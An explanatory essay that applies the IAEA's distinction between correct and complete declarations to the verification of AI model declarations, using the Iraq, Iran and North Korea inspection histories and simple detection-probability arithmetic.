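# Correctness and completeness of declarations in the forensic analysis of AI models

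## What it means for a declaration to be correct and to be complete

A declaration is a report by a state or company to an outside body about things it must disclose, such as its stocks of uranium or the AI models it has trained. The state or company is the declaring party, and the body that checks the report is the verifier. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing that the declaring party had to declare.

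Suppose an AI company has trained four large models and sends the verifier a list of three. The list accurately gives each model's size, training data and training dates. This declaration is correct but incomplete. The verifier can confirm every line and still not know about the fourth model. Nuclear inspectors ran into this problem in Iraq in 1991, where the declared material was in order but the government had not declared a weapons programme. Unlike uranium, a trained model carries marks of how its developer made it. An analyst might hope to find marks of the missing model among them, though whether that hope is reasonable depends first on what a model is.

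### Models, training and forensic analysis

If a verifier asks to see a model, the company hands over mostly a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. A modern language model has billions of weights or more. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights, by multiplying and adding, until it has a reply.

Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. The developer starts from random values, has the model predict the next piece of some text, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Computers repeat these steps over an enormous quantity of text, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips months. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called snapshots, partly so that they can restart after a hardware failure. The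 snapshots, data, code and settings together make up the training transcript, the record of the whole run.

Forensic analysts try to infer how a developer made a model, and from what, using the model's weights or only its answers to questions. For example, they can compare the weights of two models. Training runs that start from different random values normally end with weights that do not match number for number, while a model that began as a copy of another usually stays recognisably close to it. If a company declares that it trained a model from scratch, but the weights are very close to those of someone else's model, that entry in the declaration is probably false.

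All of this requires access to the models. A company may publish a finished model's weights, sell access to the model over the internet, or keep it for its own staff. A model that its developer uses but has not released is an internal model, and outsiders can neither download it nor query it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It points out that inspecting public products would miss violations that happen out of public view, such as unsafe research or a cyberattack operation. If the fourth model in the example is internal, the verifier may be unable to reach any copy of it.

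### Where the two terms come from

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that places all their nuclear material in peaceful use under inspection. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) said it had both the right and the obligation to check correctness and completeness under these agreements. Checking correctness gives assurance that the state has not diverted declared material to weapons, while checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear activities.

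For a long time the agency did little to check that declarations were complete. An article in the IAEA's bulletin describes how inspectors began by verifying that a state's first report was correct. Rockwood writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspections in the first twenty years of these agreements concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery of the Iraqi programme ended this approach, and between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies repeatedly affirmed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material.

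Some states have disputed this, arguing that the duty to check completeness comes only from the Additional Protocol, a later agreement from 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access. Rockwood replies that the original agreements already contained the duty and that the protocol merely supplied better tools. Rockwood is not neutral, having handled the legal side of safeguards at the agency for years, but the drafting history strongly supports this reading. When states negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971, one proposed that inspection should concern only "the material reported upon by the state concerned", and the others rejected the proposal.

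The IAEA now publicly reports its two findings separately. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. This broader conclusion also covers undeclared material. For 61 other states that also had an Additional Protocol in force, it could reach a conclusion only about declared material. The narrower finding means that inspectors have an answer about correctness but not yet about completeness, and it is not an accusation. In a statement to the agency's board, for instance, the EU regretted that the agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, and in the same passage commended the cooperation between the agency and the Ukrainian authorities.

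Baker and colleagues applied the division to AI. In an appendix on their method, they say they started from the IAEA's split between correct and complete declarations, citing a safeguards textbook, Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*. They changed it because they wanted a set of claims that, if all true, would logically imply compliance. A correct and complete declaration does not guarantee compliance, since a company could accurately describe all four of its models even if one of them broke the rules. Baker and colleagues therefore added a separate check that the declared models have the properties the rules require. They also applied completeness to computing power instead of models, as part of a proposal to account for all large-scale computing and search for hidden sites.

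Completeness always depends on a rule about what the declaring party must report. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines undeclared material as material that a state has not declared although its agreement requires it to. Similarly, the AI proposal covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months. If the fourth model was a small experiment below such a threshold, the list of three was complete. For AI, the rule also has to settle what counts as one model and which versions to list, because every snapshot is a working set of weights and a company may make hundreds of slightly altered versions of a single model.

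### Why the two questions need different evidence

The verifier tests correctness by comparing a declared object with what the declaring party wrote about it. For example, if a company declares that a model came from a certain training run, the verifier can ask for two neighbouring snapshots from that run, repeat the training between them, and check whether the first turns into the second.

The arithmetic that nuclear inspectors use shows how much this kind of test depends on the declaration itself. Inspectors rarely measure every container in a store, so they draw a sample. The IAEA's glossary gives the basic formula for its size:

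n = N (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to a whole number.

Here N is the number of items in the group, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the inspectors accept, and D is the smallest number of items a cheating state would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of material in question. For a store of 100 containers, where a diversion would require tampering with at least five and the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing it, the formula gives 37. If the inspectors measure 37 containers chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of catching the diversion, provided their instruments recognise a tampered container.

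Random sampling cannot show that a declaration is complete, because the population size, N, comes from the declaration itself. If a state declares a hundred containers but leaves out one in a shed, inspectors who open all hundred are certain to catch any tampering among them but have no chance of finding the one in the shed. Similarly, if a developer lists three models and omits a fourth, a verifier can test all three exhaustively without ever sampling the fourth.

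A claim of completeness is about models that nobody has presented, so to test it, the verifier has to look for a model that is not on the list. This is still true if the company adds the line "these are all our models" to its declaration. An incomplete list would then also be an incorrect one, but the verifier would have nothing new to examine.

Evidence for that search mostly has to come from elsewhere. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sorts the agency's information into what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from outside sources, such as open publications and tips from other states. The agency compares these streams, and a site missing from the state's reports may appear in the outside information. Even so, the declaring party can influence the result considerably. The article in the IAEA's bulletin holds that nobody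 can deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates to a high degree.

A test of declared objects could reveal an undeclared one if a declared object had contact with it and still shows signs of that contact. For example, if the company trained one of its three listed models on text generated by the fourth, an analyst might find signs of a source missing from the list. A test of the declaration's correctness would then also provide evidence about its completeness. Experiments are needed to determine how often this would work, and the result can be stated as a probability.

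### What a clean result is worth

Let h be the chance, before any check, that a company has a hidden model. Let d be the chance that the check would expose a hidden model if there were one. The IAEA calls d the detection probability.

Imagine a thousand companies in the same position, with h at 20%, so that 200 of them are hiding a model. A search with d at 80% exposes 160 of the 200 and misses 40. The other 800 have nothing to hide and, leaving false alarms aside, all of them pass. That makes 840 clean results, of which 40 are wrong. A company that has passed the search therefore has about a 4.8% chance of hiding a model, down from 20%. In general, the chance that remains after a clean result is

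h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

A check that looks only at the models the companies have shown cannot detect any others, so its d is zero. All thousand companies pass, including the 200 with hidden models, and the chance of a hidden model after a clean result stays at the 20% the verifier started with. Doing the check more carefully or repeating it does not change this. Repeating a search that can find hidden models does help, provided the second search does not share the blind spots of the first. Two independent searches, each with an 80% chance of finding a hidden model, lower the figure to about 1%.

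Leaving out false alarms makes little difference here. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate for its accounting tests at around 1%. At that rate, 792 innocent companies would pass instead of 800, and the remaining chance would still round to 4.8%.

The two inputs, h and d, are a more serious difficulty. The formula does not supply h, and people will disagree about it. A verifier who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company is hiding something will still put the chance at about 17% after the same clean search. The other input, d, must be the chance of exposing a model that somebody is trying to hide. Baker and colleagues assume that a cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely. If so, a detection rate measured on models that nobody tried to hide will be too high.

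With these quantities, we can distinguish three possible results of checking whether a declaration is complete.

One undeclared model is enough to refute the claim that a declaration is complete, and if the verifier has that model's weights, there is little left to dispute. A statistical hint is weaker evidence because it may be a false alarm. If the test detects 80% of hidden models (d = 80%) and has a false alarm rate of 1%, the thousand companies produce 160 true alarms and 8 false ones, so an alarm is right about 95% of the time. If the test detects only 5% of hidden models, there are 10 true alarms and the same 8 false ones, so an alarm is right only about 56% of the time.

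A check can also support the claim, without proving it, if it could have exposed a hidden model and did not. The difference between 20% and 4.8% is useful, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence. Critics of the IAEA's efforts have objected that nobody can prove a negative, and the agency agrees in the strict sense. Hans Blix, its director-general in the 1990s, told the board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. Rockwood gives Iraq in 2003 as an example of what inspectors can still establish. They had looked for signs that the weapons programme had resumed and found none, so they could conclude with high confidence that it had not, and they were right.

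A check can also neither strengthen nor weaken the claim, which happens whenever d is zero. This result is easy to confuse with support, since in both cases the verifier reports finding nothing wrong. In 1995 Blix compared it to a person looking for a lost key beside a lit street lamp because it is easier to look there, even though the key was lost somewhere else.

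## Iraq, 1991: declared material in order, a weapons programme undeclared

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA required it to declare all its nuclear material. Before 1991, inspectors checked its declarations at four places, all inside the Tuwaitha research centre south of Baghdad: two research reactors, a store of fresh fuel and a very small pilot plant for making fuel. Richard Hooper, who went on 15 inspections in Iraq after the war, lists these places in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, conversations among former inspectors recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The centre had hundreds of buildings, and the earth bank around it, more than 30 metres high, hid most of the site from visiting inspectors. Iraq had built the bank after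 Israeli aircraft bombed a third reactor there in 1981.

### What the accounts could show

Inspectors treated nuclear material much as an auditor treats stock in a warehouse. For each area of a plant they worked out

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should show 550 kg. If the measured stock is 549 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. A small gap is normal because instruments are never exact. Inspectors ask whether this one is too large for measurement error to explain. Seals and cameras help them trust the figures between visits.

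Whether a loss of nuclear material matters depends on how much a bomb needs. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, define a "significant quantity" as the amount at which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear weapon. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) and 75 kg in uranium below that level.

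The inspectors aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity in about the time a state would need to turn the material into a form usable in weapons. That meant one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency set these deadlines on the assumption that the state might already have a hidden plant ready to process the material it took, but it expected to notice such plants through material going missing from the declared ones.

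The method fails if the hidden plant has its own supply. A state that mines its own ore and processes it elsewhere changes none of the four terms in the equation, so the declared plant's books can still balance. According to Carlson and colleagues, the agency recognised that a state might have a separate programme. It thought inspectors using the methods of the time would have nothing to observe, and that governments would never let them search their territory for secret plants, so it relied on other states to pass on what their intelligence services found. The safeguards agreement did allow a special inspection at an undeclared location, but in Iraq the agency had no information about where to ask for one.

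### What the inspectors found after the war

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 ordered the country to disclose and give up its weapons programmes. It let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq at any time, which one of them later called "dream conditions for verification". On 19 April, Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later, as the inspector David Kay recounts in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, it amended this to acknowledge what it had reported to the IAEA before the war and a peaceful research programme centred on Tuwaitha. The amended declaration was reasonably accurate about Iraq's known assets, but it left out every site built specifically for the weapons programme.

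The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and began with the declared material. Demetrius Perricos, who directed operations, recalls in the PNNL conversations that Iraqi staff had moved the spent fuel during the bombing to pools of water on a farm between Tuwaitha and Baghdad. The inspectors eventually got the Iraqis to reveal the place, and measured the fuel there. The unused fuel included 68 Soviet-made assemblies enriched to 80%, according to a United Nations report. The agency later concluded, in findings that the Acronym Institute has reproduced, that it had accounted for all nuclear material of significance to the weapons programme and removed everything usable in a weapon.

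Before the war, the declared fuel was in the locations listed in the accounts, but this did not show what Iraq meant to do with it. In 1990 Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from this fuel for a bomb, which the war interrupted. Iraq admitted to the programme in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected.

Meanwhile, part of the first team had visited Tarmiya, which Iraqi officials described as a chemical plant. It had very high ceilings and an unusually large electricity supply. Back in Vienna, a veteran of the American wartime bomb project sorted the team's photographs into two piles. He said the larger halls were for enriching uranium to about 5% and the smaller ones for enriching it further, as at Oak Ridge in the 1940s.

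He had recognised electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine called a calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, so a separate pocket can collect them. At Tuwaitha, the inspectors had seen huge magnets that the Iraqis said were for physics experiments. Laboratories there also held many uranium samples and had been making uranium tetrachloride, the compound that calutrons use.

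In June, Iraqi officials refused to let the second team into sites it wanted to inspect. Near Falluja, Iraqi soldiers fired at inspectors who were chasing and photographing trucks carrying away large circular magnets. On 7 July, Iraq issued a new declaration admitting the electromagnetic programme. The new declaration was still partly false. A 1997 IAEA report, republished by FAS, an association of American scientists, records that Iraq went on denying the purpose of its Al Atheer site and the place where it had developed centrifuges, another means of enrichment. Inspectors found documents on the weapons work during a search that a United Nations chronology dates to between 22 and 30 September.

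Physics Today (1992) described a programme spread over several sites: experiments on enrichment and plutonium at Tuwaitha, industrial enrichment at Tarmiya, a duplicate of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, and bomb design at Al Atheer. A plant at Al Jesira made the feed material. Iraq had produced industrial quantities of uranium tetrachloride from its own ore, but according to the findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it had itself produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, much less than a significant quantity. The danger lay in the capacity Iraq was building. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, a former inspector judged that Iraq could have been producing large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

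The accounts of declared material revealed none of this. American satellite images led the inspectors to suspicious buildings, and an Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic programme to American officials in 1991. The rest came from the inspectors' own photographs and samples, and finally from Iraqi documents. However, much of the evidence had been inside a declared site, Tuwaitha. Hooper says every part of the weapons programme began there, where inspectors had been regularly visiting the wrong buildings. Wider access to places the agency already knew about might have exposed the programme years earlier.

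### From special inspections to the Additional Protocol

The agency's governing board first tried to make better use of its existing powers. In 1991 it told the director-general to check that South Africa's first inventory was complete. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if the agency had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activity. It also took up a proposal that states should report new plants earlier. The new rule required a state to describe a plant as soon as it had decided to build it, rather than the normal 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A state could previously leave a half-built enrichment plant off its declaration legally, but that omission would now make the declaration incomplete.

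In February 1993, after plutonium samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The right to inspect undeclared sites is of limited use if the agency rarely knows which sites to name and the state can turn inspectors away.

An advisory group had been working on a broader reform since late 1991 and reported in April 1993. Hooper then wrote a plan, which the board endorsed that December, and managed the resulting work. It was called Programme 93+2 because the agency hoped to finish within two years, in time for a 1995 conference on the treaty. The programme divided the possible measures by whether the agency already had the legal authority for them. The agency could already take environmental samples at declared facilities, make some inspections unannounced and analyse more outside information.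 It decided to seek new authority from states for fuller declarations and access beyond declared facilities. A committee negotiated these terms from 1996, and the board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each state decides whether to conclude its own protocol based on the model.

The older agreements mainly covered nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Under the protocol, a state must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear waste, every building on a nuclear site, research on producing and processing nuclear fuel, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. This makes omissions harder to sustain, because a state hiding an enrichment plant must also hide the ore that feeds it, the workshop that builds its machines and the engineers' earlier research, or give consistent false accounts of them all. Hooper, writing for the IAEA (2003), describes how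 analysts check for consistency, for example by asking whether the uranium a state mines and imports matches what its declared plants use, and whether the state has acquired equipment that its declared programme does not need, as Iraq had in large quantities.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. At Tuwaitha, they could have gone from the reactor to the physics building on the same afternoon. Two hours is very little time to remove large magnets, though a determined state could still move documents or small items. Complementary access also lets inspectors check that an abandoned plant is out of use and follow up contradictions at places away from nuclear sites.

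Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for traces of undeclared work. Plants that process uranium shed microscopic particles, which settle on walls, floors and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. If a plant has declared enrichment only up to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs explaining. Either someone has used the plant for undeclared work, or the particle came from somewhere else, perhaps on second-hand equipment. A sample from a declared site can therefore provide evidence about an undeclared one.

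Under the protocol, inspectors can take samples well beyond the declared facilities, but they can detect a hidden plant only by sampling somewhere its particles have reached. If the plant never exchanges people, material or equipment with a declared site, it may leave no trace there. To find it without knowing its location, inspectors would have to sample across a wide area, which the protocol does not allow until the board has approved the method and the arrangements for using it.

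### The broader conclusion and the dispute over how to reach it

After a state brings a protocol into force, the agency spends one to several years comparing the state's declarations with everything else it knows before it can draw the broader conclusion. It then reviews that conclusion every year.

The conclusion also changes how closely inspectors watch declared material. Spent fuel is little use for a bomb until a reprocessing plant has extracted the plutonium. If the agency is confident that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it has more time to notice missing spent fuel, and Hooper reports that the agency lengthened the deadline for doing so from three months to a year. This is sensible, but it means that a mistaken judgement about completeness would also weaken the check on correctness.

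According to the EU's statement on the agency's annual report for 2025 (EU, 2026), 75 states have the broader conclusion, the same number as for 2024, and the agency is still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements in force. Many of those 63 have little or no nuclear industry. Of the 53 states without nuclear weapons that had nuclear facilities and both agreements in 2018, Carlson and colleagues count 42 with the conclusion.

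For a state without a protocol in force, the agency draws a formal conclusion only about declared material, not about completeness. The dispute over whether its authority to check completeness comes from the original agreement or only from the protocol therefore has little effect on the annual conclusions. The dispute matters more when the agency receives a tip about such a state and wants to pursue it.

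A second dispute began in 2012 over the state-level concept, the agency's method for deciding where to put its effort. Previously, inspectors applied nearly the same procedures to every reactor of a given type, in any country. Under the state-level concept, analysts work out how a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, including through hidden plants, and plan inspections around those routes. Inspectors may therefore treat two states with identical reactors differently.

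Several states objected that the agency had not properly explained the concept or asked the board to approve it, and that the concept could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. The agency and its supporters replied that a comprehensive agreement covers the whole state, so it makes little sense to judge each building separately. After two years of argument, the member states adopted a resolution in 2014 that kept the concept but required the agency to stay strictly within existing agreements and to consult each state about the approach planned for it.

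The critics were right that this kind of judgement is harder to audit. For declared plutonium, the agency can state how large a loss it aims to detect and how likely it is to detect it. Carlson and colleagues point out that the significant quantity does not apply to undeclared work, because even a small amount is a violation. They also say that the agency still needs methods for assessing how well it detects such work. Nobody has a good figure for d, the chance that the search would expose a hidden programme. But the uniform procedures that the critics preferred had the weakness that Iraq exploited. The 2014 compromise made the process more open but did not provide an estimate of d.

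### Iran and the loss of access

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily for a time and most recently stopped doing so in February 2021. It also stopped following the rule on early notice of new plants. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no complementary access anywhere in the country. They have also been unable to enter the workshops that make centrifuges, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

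For the next four years the agency could still check much of what Iran declared. By June 2025 it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. But it could not give assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations.

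On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), more than a year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran's declaration is more complete because the plant is on the official list of its 22 declared facilities, but the agency has been unable to check whether anything Iran has told it about the plant is correct.

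In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed in September on steps for resuming inspections, then cancelled the agreement on 20 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, it did so in response to a board resolution, passed with 19 of 35 votes, that pressed Iran to account for its enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. An interim accord between Iran and the United States in June seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said the accord gave inspectors access, but that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans for this.

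By November 2026 the bombed sites were still closed. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in June and September, but it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so the visits revealed little about the main concern. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of further attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), but said it would resume its obligations in full once conditions allowed. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The attacks did interrupt the inspections, and the agency has condemned attacks on nuclear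 facilities. But Iran had given up the protocol four years before the attacks, and the agency maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

As a result, the agency can no longer vouch even for the declared material. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify material of this kind every month. The EU noted that, for 2025, the agency could not draw any conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. In early 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images gave the agency a reason to ask for access but could not show whether the vehicles were removing anything.

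If inspectors return, Grossi wants them to check first whether their seals are intact and whether any material is missing. A shortfall would be hard to interpret, because the bombing may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium and Iran may have moved some. If Iran moved some, material that inspectors had once weighed and sealed would be at an undeclared location, and they would have to search for it as if Iran had never declared it.

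## North Korea, 1992: declared plutonium that revealed undeclared production

A year after the discoveries in Iraq, inspectors in North Korea found evidence of undeclared work in material that the government had shown them. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, which listed its nuclear material and plants.

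The list was longer than the agency expected. Fischer (1997) says in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that until then the agency had officially known only of a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small test assembly. North Korea now also declared a working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, a fuel factory and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

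A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel. To extract it, workers dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive liquid waste. One run is called a campaign. North Korea said it had carried out a single campaign at the laboratory, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that North Korea declared recovering about 90 grams of plutonium and losing about 40 grams to waste. The 90 grams were about 1% of the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. North Korea also told the agency that its scientists had separated a few grams in an experiment in 1975, using fuel from the research reactor.

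### How the inspectors dated the plutonium

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. North Korea agreed to this voluntarily. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos recalls that the North Koreans did not know what the wipes could reveal, because the agency had only just acquired the technique, through its work in Iraq. The technique could detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium.

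Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so a newly purified batch starts with almost none, and more then builds up at a known rate. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation is

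t = 14.3 × ln(1 + r) / ln 2 years.

Suppose a new batch contains 1,000 atoms of plutonium-241. After one year, about 47 have become americium-241 and 953 remain, so the ratio of americium to plutonium is about 0.05. After three years, about 135 have decayed and 865 remain, so the ratio is about 0.16. Americium-241 also decays, but its half-life is over 400 years, so we can ignore its decay here.

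If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in mid-1990, a laboratory measuring it two years later should have found a ratio of about 0.10. A ratio of 0.05 would point to 1991, and 0.16 to 1989. These figures are idealised, but Albright reports that the agency's measurements fitted separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Several things can distort such a date. If the chemists do not remove all the americium, the plutonium looks older than it is. If a sample mixes two batches, its apparent age falls between theirs. Residue from the 1975 experiment could therefore conceivably make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1989, but not from 1991. Cleaning is a more serious problem, because the operators had used solvents inside the glove boxes. If the solvents removed americium more readily than plutonium, the remaining plutonium would look too young. To check this, the agency also analysed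 samples from nearby areas where the operators had never used solvents, and found the same kind of discrepancy.

The method dates only the most recent purification. North Korea might have purified the same 90 grams again in 1991. That would have contradicted its account of a single campaign but would not have produced more plutonium. The evidence for more plutonium came from comparing the product with the waste.

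### Why the plutonium and the waste should have matched

In a working reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. Some of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Chemical separation cannot change that share, because isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The purified plutonium and the traces left in the waste should therefore contain the same mix of isotopes if they came from the same fuel.

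In North Korea, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared product, which implied that the plant had processed additional fuel. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), its director-general, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". If the declared plutonium came from one batch of fuel and the declared waste from another, there should also have been waste from the first batch and plutonium from the second, neither of which North Korea had shown the inspectors.

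The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again suggested that the plant had separated more plutonium than declared.

North Korea said the discrepancies had innocent explanations. In *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, its UN ambassador, Pak (1995), circulated a reply from the country's atomic energy department. The department said that scientists had poured solution from the 1975 experiment into the waste tank, which changed the mix of isotopes there. It also said the discrepancy over irradiation arose because the agency had used an average figure instead of calculating separately for the damaged rods.

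Both explanations are physically possible. Old solution would alter the waste, and irradiation can be several times greater at the centre of a reactor than at its edge. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account might explain a few of the discrepancies. But solution in a waste tank would not explain the measurements from the glove boxes, where workers handled the finished plutonium. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its account. The evidence for undeclared campaigns was therefore strong, even if some discrepancies had innocent causes.

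### The request for a special inspection

The agency wanted to find the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs proper storage. The waste would therefore be much harder to hide than the plutonium, and samples of it could help show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

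In the autumn of 1992, the agency received American satellite photographs of two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. One had the pattern of round and square holes found at waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors, including the one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later photographs showed that North Korea had covered this site with earth and planted trees. The other site was a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two storeys and trenches leading to the laboratory, possibly for pipes, but workers had since piled earth around the lower storey. When two agency officials visited in September, before the agency had these photographs, they saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control.

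North Korea had earlier invited the agency to visit any site, but it now refused to let inspectors examine these two, saying that they were military and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country. The complaint about intelligence had some basis. Hooper says in the PNNL conversations that the agency's board had previously opposed using information that not all states could provide. However, the agency's suspicions began with its own samples. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first discrepancies to July 1992, before the photographs arrived.

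On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never before used this power to demand access to an undeclared site. After seeing the photographs in a closed session, the board called on North Korea on 25 February to comply and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the demand to inspect its military sites.

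On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement for refusing access and referred the matter to the Security Council. The board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that any had.

The fuel in the Yongbyon reactor was another source of evidence about the past. North Korea maintained that almost all of the original fuel was still inside. Original rods should have shown signs of eight years' irradiation by 1994, and any that North Korea had secretly loaded in 1989 would have shown less. Because irradiation also depends on a rod's position, the agency asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions when the operators next unloaded the reactor. In May 1994 the operators unloaded it quickly and refused to let inspectors choose the rods. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead,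 but by then nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been.

That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. Under the deal, the agency would have to wait at least five years before inspecting the two suspected waste sites. Fischer notes that at the end of 1995 the agency still could not verify that the initial report was complete.

### How much plutonium was missing

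The inspectors could not tell from the samples how much undeclared plutonium there was, because the analysis measured ratios. A gram and a kilogram from the same batch have the same share of plutonium-240 and the same ratio of americium to plutonium. The inspectors considered two possible sources: the research reactor, which could have supplied at most a few tens of grams, and the larger Yongbyon reactor, which could have supplied several kilograms.

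Albright based his estimate of the larger possibility on the Yongbyon reactor's 1989 shutdown. The American defence secretary said publicly that the shutdown lasted 100 days, but another official later put it closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and judged that North Korea could have removed at least half of its roughly 50 tonnes of fuel in that time. The isotopes in the agency's samples suggested that each tonne contained 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. Between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel would have held about 7 to 14 kg, and recovering 90% of this would have yielded 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. Nobody outside North Korea knew how many tonnes, if any, the operators had removed.

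NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* gives the State Department's plutonium estimate as 6–8 kg and the CIA's as 8–9 kg, while some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts estimated as much as 24 kg. The 24 kg figure is difficult to reconcile with the agency's samples, since by Albright's figures the entire reactor would have contained only about 14 kg in 1989.

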